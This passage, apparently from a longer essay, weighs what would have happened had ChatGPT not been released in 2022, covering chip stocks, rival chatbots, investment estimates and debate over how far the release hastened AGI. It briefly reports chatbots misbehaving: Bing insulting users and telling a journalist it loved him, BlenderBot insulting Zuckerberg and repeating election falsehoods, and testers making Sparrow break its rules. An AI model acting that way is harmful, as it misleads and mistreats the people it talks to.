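The copy overhang was clearly larger in 2025 than in 2022, but the release enlarged it only if there would have been fewer chips without the release. The table shows how many Nvidia chips there would have been at the end of 2025 under three assumptions about growth after 2022. The actual number was about 12 million H100 equivalents.

| Assumed growth without the release | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Actual stock compared with this |
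|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year, as from 2019 to 2022 | 13 million | 0.9× |
| 1.7× a year, as in 2023 | 4 million | 3× |
| The same number added each year as in 2022 | 2.4 million | 5× |

If the first row is right, the release didn't enlarge the stock. That row is the simplest extrapolation, but growing 2.5-fold a year from a larger base takes much more money than it did in 2019, and the hyperscalers were planning flat budgets when ChatGPT came out. The other two rows show a substantial increase, but they attribute everything that happened after the release to it, including the effects of GPT-4 and coding agents. Some of the chips had little to do with chatbots. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from the middle of that year suggested that it was using about half of its chips for recommendations and advertising.

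Even a large increase in chips wouldn't settle whether Altman was right, because his argument also depends on how much sooner early progress brings AGI. Suppose AGI had arrived at the end of 2025. In the second row, the smaller stock would have needed about two more years to reach 12 million. The release would have lowered the copy overhang if it had brought AGI forward by more than two years, and raised it otherwise. In the third row, the break-even point is about 18 years.

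Better algorithms could shorten those times a great deal. Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If that also applied to running a model, and if it continued at the same pace without ChatGPT, the break-even point would fall to about eight months in the second row and fifteen in the third. This is the best numerical case for Altman's argument, but it assumes that the release had no effect on algorithms. The money the release attracted also paid for researchers to improve them.

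## What would have happened without the release?

Without ChatGPT, the number of these chips that companies bought would have depended on what OpenAI and its competitors did instead. OpenAI could have released a similar chatbot six months later, at the end of May 2023. It could have kept selling its models to software developers and left another company to launch the first popular chatbot. Or all the leading AI companies could have kept their chatbots from the public. People who disagree about ChatGPT's importance may simply be comparing its release with different alternatives.

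### The other chatbots of 2022

Seven other systems existed by November 2022. The last column is a judgement for those the public had not yet used freely.

| System | State in November 2022 | Main obstacle | Likely reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | In use by staff, with a restricted public demo | Toxic output and Google's reputation | Large audience, harsh criticism of errors |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | Research prototype | No plan for a consumer product | Favourable, if DeepMind had opened it widely |
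| Claude (Anthropic) | Trained, in internal testing | Fear of starting a race | Close to ChatGPT's, but for fewer users |
| Character.AI | Open to the public since September | Built for entertainment | Devoted users, little notice from large companies |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Public demo since August | Poor answers | Mockery, then indifference |
| Galactica (Meta) | Demo withdrawn | False scientific claims | Hostile |
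| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Trained, in testing | Unfinished safety work | At least as strong as ChatGPT's |

Google had been working on a chatbot the longest. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer built one called Meena, which became LaMDA when Google gave it more data and computing power, according to 9to5Google (2023). Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* says the two men asked Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into Google Assistant and later to offer a public demo. Executives repeatedly refused. They worried that the chatbot didn't meet the company's policies on safety and fairness, Android Police reports, and in 2021 the pair left to start Character.AI.

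Google let a few outsiders try LaMDA. Fortune (2023) describes a trial in which invited authors used a writing tool based on it. In 2022 Google also opened AI Test Kitchen, an app with a restricted version. Sundar Pichai explained the restrictions on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026. He said Google had no complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT, and that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic".

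Pichai's estimate of when Google would have launched its chatbot has moved later. In October 2025 he said it would have taken a few months, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. On Cheeky Pint he imagined a parallel world in which Google shipped it "nine months later or something like that", which would be the end of August 2023 if counted from ChatGPT's release.

Even nine months looks optimistic. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was already famous, Google's AI chief Jeff Dean told employees that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a small startup and had to move more conservatively, according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Google then lowered its standards to move faster. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes a meeting at which Jen Gennai,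 who led AI governance, said products might need a fairness score of only 80 or 85 per cent, instead of 99. Without ChatGPT, Google would have had little reason to accept the lower score.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked at Google before leaving to start the AI company Inflection. In ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*, he says that about half the people at Google thought LaMDA would never be safe and would undermine search, while the other half saw it as the future of search and were "desperate to try and ship it". He later ran AI at Microsoft, a competitor, which may bias his account, but Google's repeated refusals to release LaMDA support it.

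DeepMind, which Google already owned, had trained its chatbot Sparrow on human feedback, which LaMDA lacked, and given it 23 rules, such as not pretending to be a person. In DeepMind's tests, published in September 2022, people judged Sparrow's answers to factual questions plausible and supported by evidence 78 per cent of the time. Testers who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in January 2023 that the company might offer Sparrow in a private beta that year. Google was therefore technically closer to a product like ChatGPT than LaMDA's problems suggest, but DeepMind and the laboratory that built LaMDA were still separate.

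Claude was the closest substitute for ChatGPT. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning*, reports that Anthropic finished training it in the summer of 2022. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held it back for more safety testing because he didn't want to start a race. He told Perrigo in 2024 that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". According to NDTV, he said in February 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He presumably meant the months between that summer and ChatGPT's release on 30 November.

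*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examines costly signals, which are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. The paper uses Claude's delay as an example. By giving up revenue it could not recover, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur" (quoted in The Decoder). Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman confronted her about the paper. The delay is good evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but the public didn't know about Claude in 2022, so the signal can't have done much to restrain other companies at the time.

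If Anthropic had released Claude in autumn 2022, people would probably have liked it, but most of them couldn't have used it. OpenAI ran out of chips within weeks of releasing ChatGPT, even with Microsoft's help, and Anthropic had about 50 employees. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in Anthropic, went bankrupt on 11 November.

Character.AI, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica were all released before ChatGPT, and none of them led Google to reorganize, which shows that a free chat window was not enough to prompt that reaction. Character.AI let people talk to invented or famous characters and warned them that everything the characters said was made up. Meta's BlenderBot 3 had as many weights as GPT-3 and could search the web, but reporters soon got it to insult Mark Zuckerberg and repeat false claims about the 2020 American election. Meta launched Galactica, a model for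 scientific writing, on 15 November and withdrew the demo within three days, after scientists shared fluent nonsense it had produced.

GPT-4 was the most capable of the seven, and OpenAI had finished training it in August. It was also the most likely to reach the public soon, since OpenAI needed revenue and Microsoft wanted the model for Bing.

### Did fear of rivals hasten the release?

OpenAI's decision may have been a response to these systems. The New York Times reported that the company wanted to avoid being upstaged. In an online discussion of Anthropic's release policy, one participant claimed that OpenAI employees had heard what Claude could do, and gave roughly a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration.

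The idea that Claude prompted OpenAI to build ChatGPT is only a guess, and the timing makes it less likely. According to Kahn, OpenAI began building its chatbot in early 2022, months before Anthropic finished training Claude. Knowing about Claude could still have affected when OpenAI released ChatGPT, or its decision to return to a general chatbot after trying specialist ones.

Another participant replied that Anthropic still deserved credit, because releasing a model speeds up AI more than demonstrating it in public, and demonstrating it speeds up AI more than building a model that competitors hear about. This seems right, but it also means that Anthropic could have contributed to the race just by training Claude. In a separate 2023 discussion, someone guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AI progress forward by three to five months, mostly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and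 GPT-4 earlier.

If OpenAI chose the release date because it feared that Claude or LaMDA would come out first, it is hard to imagine the company waiting six months unless a competitor had looked less threatening or OpenAI had cared less about being first.

### If OpenAI had waited six months

If OpenAI had waited anyway, the outcome would have depended largely on whether GPT-4 still came out in March 2023. If it had, the world would have gone without a successful chatbot for three and a half months rather than six. One participant in the 2023 discussion took the Times' reporting to imply that OpenAI had rushed out features it would otherwise have released with GPT-4, in which case the public would have got both at once.

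The same participant described two simple models of investment. In one, excitement about ChatGPT was already so great that time was the only limit on how fast money and talent could enter the field, so each month of delay in the release would have delayed investment by a month. In the other, investment depended on how impressive the best public AI was. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive without ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's earlier release made little difference. The participant expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

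Developers who already had enough money would have kept working. OpenAI would have continued testing GPT-4, and Nvidia would have continued making H100s. When the rush came, more of these chips would have been available than in early 2023, so buyers could have made up some of the lost time. A six-month delay in the release would therefore probably have delayed spending by less than six months.

The release alerted politicians as well as investors, so without it governments would also have started paying attention to AI later. For anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI, this is a drawback of a delayed release.

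### If OpenAI had sold only to developers

OpenAI could have decided that running a consumer product was a distraction. Its customers would then have built chatbots on its models. Perplexity launched its search chatbot on 7 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT, using a GPT-3.5 model. But each conversation cost OpenAI several cents, and a startup couldn't have given away millions of them a day for long, so the first hugely popular chatbot needed a rich owner or backer.

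Microsoft is the obvious candidate to have released the first popular chatbot instead, because it had early access to GPT-4 and little search revenue to lose. The Bing chatbot it launched in February 2023 gives some idea of how people would have reacted. It fascinated many people, but it also insulted users and told a journalist that it loved him, and Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations. If the first popular chatbot had come from a large company and behaved this way, other companies might have been more cautious.

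Which companies could have released a similar chatbot depends partly on whether it needed RLHF to be good enough for the public. If it did, only OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were known to be close to ready. Google and Character.AI also had a chance if training on well-written sample conversations would have worked nearly as well. In early 2023, people argued about whether Bing's behaviour showed what happens without RLHF or whether Microsoft had just trained it badly. One person pointed out that Bing repeated itself a lot, which earlier models without RLHF had not done.

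Which company launched a chatbot first would also have affected the size of the boom. If Google had been first, it would have had no competitor to panic about and could have kept the chatbot away from its search advertisements. OpenAI had no older business to protect, and its success threatened the search advertising that paid for Google's research. Probably no other company, except perhaps Microsoft, would have frightened Google as much.

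### If every leading developer had held back

Amodei compared his decision about Claude to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. The comparison fits OpenAI better than Google. Google could protect its search revenue by waiting, as long as nobody else launched a chatbot. OpenAI, which launched first, couldn't wait as comfortably because it was spending far more than it earned, and it had a great deal to gain from a launch and little to lose.

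Even if OpenAI had joined the others, smaller companies would still have been free to try. Character.AI was already open, and Inflection was building a chatbot of its own. Meta had begun LLaMA before ChatGPT's release, and once its weights were online, outsiders could turn it into a chatbot cheaply. (The Stanford team that did so would have needed another source of sample answers if OpenAI had also stopped selling to developers.)

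Later events don't suggest that voluntary restraint would have lasted long. In 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy so that it would delay a potentially catastrophic model only while it believed it had a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic had earlier held back Claude at its own expense, but it was no longer willing to promise such a delay regardless of what its competitors did. An agreement would have been easier in 2022, when the stakes were lower and there were fewer competitors, but nobody was negotiating one. Without an agreement, restraint might have lasted a year or two at most.

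### A ten-billion-dollar estimate from 2023

In early 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, published a post on whether this work had done more good than harm. In the comments, a critic, apparently Oliver Habryka, argued that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

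The critic gave RLHF most of the credit and denied that ChatGPT was overdetermined, arguing that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 without a similar product and that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up its own RLHF training. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens the argument. However, DeepMind had trained Sparrow with RLHF, which weakens the claim about other laboratories. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also thought $10 billion was far too high, and asked what the total investment in AI was.

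The critic guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion in startups and the rest inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. The amount might vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. That left $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain:

$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion

$500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125 billion

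ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 per cent of this to be worth $10 billion, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano pointed out a flaw in the method, and correcting it helps the critic. When many independent causes affect a total, their variances add up, not their sizes. A hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion give a standard deviation of √(100 × 10²) = $100 billion, so a single cause can be worth $10 billion while explaining only 1 per cent of the variance.

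$10 billion no longer seemed unreasonable to Christiano when compared with such a large total. It would increase the total by 2 to 5 per cent, which he thought would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Allowing for other factors, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

The critic preferred eight to sixteen weeks, for three reasons. Money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so might count three to five times as much. There was a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than anyone expected. And new investment would attract further investment. The critic worried even more that ChatGPT would bring in more companies, and that regulation would be harder with both Google and Microsoft committed to AI.

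### What six months are worth

Christiano had suggested that it would be more sensible to ask how many dollars ChatGPT moved forward in time, and by how much. This is easy to calculate if spending grows at a steady rate. Suppose it grows by 77 per cent a year, slightly more than the 72 per cent that Epoch AI found for the hyperscalers. If the release brought spending forward by six months, then spending at any date is what it would otherwise have been half a year later:

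actual spending ÷ spending without the release = 1.77^0.5 ≈ 1.33

So spending is a third higher than it would have been, even though the release only made the boom start earlier. That is about $100 billion of the four largest hyperscalers' $416 billion in capex in 2025, and about $160 billion of the $650 billion they planned for 2026.

A lasting rise in the growth rate would instead widen the gap between actual spending and spending without the release every year. Suppose spending would have grown by 50 per cent a year without the release and grows by 77 per cent with it. The table shows actual spending as a multiple of what it would have been.

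| Years since the boom began | Six months earlier, same growth | Growth of 77% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.94 |

The earlier start has the larger effect for the first year and a half. After that, the faster growth does, and its effect keeps increasing. The two effects differ most once the boom ends. If growth slowed to 10 per cent a year, spending with a six-month head start would soon be only about 5 per cent higher than without it, but the gap from four years of faster growth would remain.

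An earlier start to the boom raises spending only while spending is growing. Total hyperscaler capex was flat in the first half of 2023, so shifting it by six months would have changed little that year. A lasting rise needs a continuing cause, such as new laboratories that each want to train their own models, and the release probably helped create some of those. But the compute used for the largest training runs has stayed close to its earlier trend, which makes a large and permanent increase in the growth rate less plausible.

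The same arithmetic can also be used to check Christiano's estimate. If spending grows 77 per cent a year, spending that is always 2 per cent higher runs ln 1.02 ÷ ln 1.77 ≈ 0.035 years ahead, or just under two weeks, and spending that is always 5 per cent higher runs about four and a half weeks ahead. His estimate of one to two weeks for AGI is roughly half these leads, which is sensible if AI progress depends on ideas and people as well as money.

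Later spending has made several assumptions on both sides out of date. At the rate planned for 2026, a one-month head start amounts to about $30 billion of capex, three times the critic's entire estimate. Treating the effect as a fixed sum, or as a percentage of one year's investment, therefore made it look much smaller than it could become.

The range of $200 billion to $500 billion was probably too high for 2023. Stanford later counted $104 billion of private investment in AI companies, close to the critic's guess for startups, but the four hyperscalers' entire capex was only $154 billion, including Amazon's warehouses. Another commenter objected at the time that a company couldn't usefully invest $50 billion in AI in one year because it would have to hire about 55,000 people, assuming $300,000 per employee and $2 of equipment for every $1 of salary. That objection was fair for 2023 but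 failed for later years, because the companies spent the money on chips and buildings, which need few extra staff.

The argument about weeks is still unsettled. Spending turned out far higher than anyone in the exchange seems to have expected, but that could be because ChatGPT had a large effect or because there were many other causes. The critic's fear about new competitors has held up better than the dollar figure, since xAI, Mistral and the Chinese laboratories are now training their own models.

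### Was the boom overdetermined?

Investors were already excited about generative AI in October 2022. That month Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, and Jasper, which sold marketing text written by OpenAI's models, raised $125 million at $1.5 billion. Microsoft was negotiating a much larger investment in OpenAI. GPT-4 was ready for testing, and Copilot had shown that programmers would pay for AI. Pichai said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that progress in coding may have been "a signal we were missing". Since coding agents account for much of the demand for compute in 2026, programming might have led to a similar boom even if chatbots had disappointed.

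Pichai also compared ChatGPT to YouTube and Instagram, which had surprised Google and Facebook. He said consumer internet companies should expect such surprises because people outside them are always building prototypes. If he is right, someone would have made a popular chatbot even without ChatGPT, and which company did it was partly luck.

But the people best placed to foresee the boom did not act on what they knew. Google's employees had used LaMDA for years. When Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed in June 2022 that it was sentient, newspapers around the world covered the story, but few readers could try LaMDA themselves, and the publicity did not set off a rush to build chatbots. Google fired Lemoine, and Fortune (2022) reports that in September Pichai was still saying there was "a long way to go". OpenAI also expected little from ChatGPT. This suggests that neither a capable model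 nor news about one was enough to start the boom, and that executives needed to see millions of people choosing to use one.

The participant who blamed Anthropic for speeding up AI distrusted the argument that someone else would have done it anyway, because it assumes a lot about a world nobody can observe and ignores side effects, such as a new company persuading investors that competition is possible. This objection is a good reason not to treat the next chatbot as a perfect replacement for ChatGPT, but it is less persuasive against the narrower claim that another chatbot would have appeared fairly soon.

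The two positions are compatible, because the boom could have needed one visible success that any of several companies could have supplied. Suppose four launches were likely in 2023, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and a smaller company, and each had a 40 per cent chance of catching on. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent.

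Companies' decisions about whether to release a chatbot were not really independent. One embarrassing failure could have discouraged the other large companies. Google had apparently been made cautious by the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to be offensive. But OpenAI was less likely to be put off, because it had already trained GPT-4, depended on Microsoft's money, and had few other ways to earn back what it spent.
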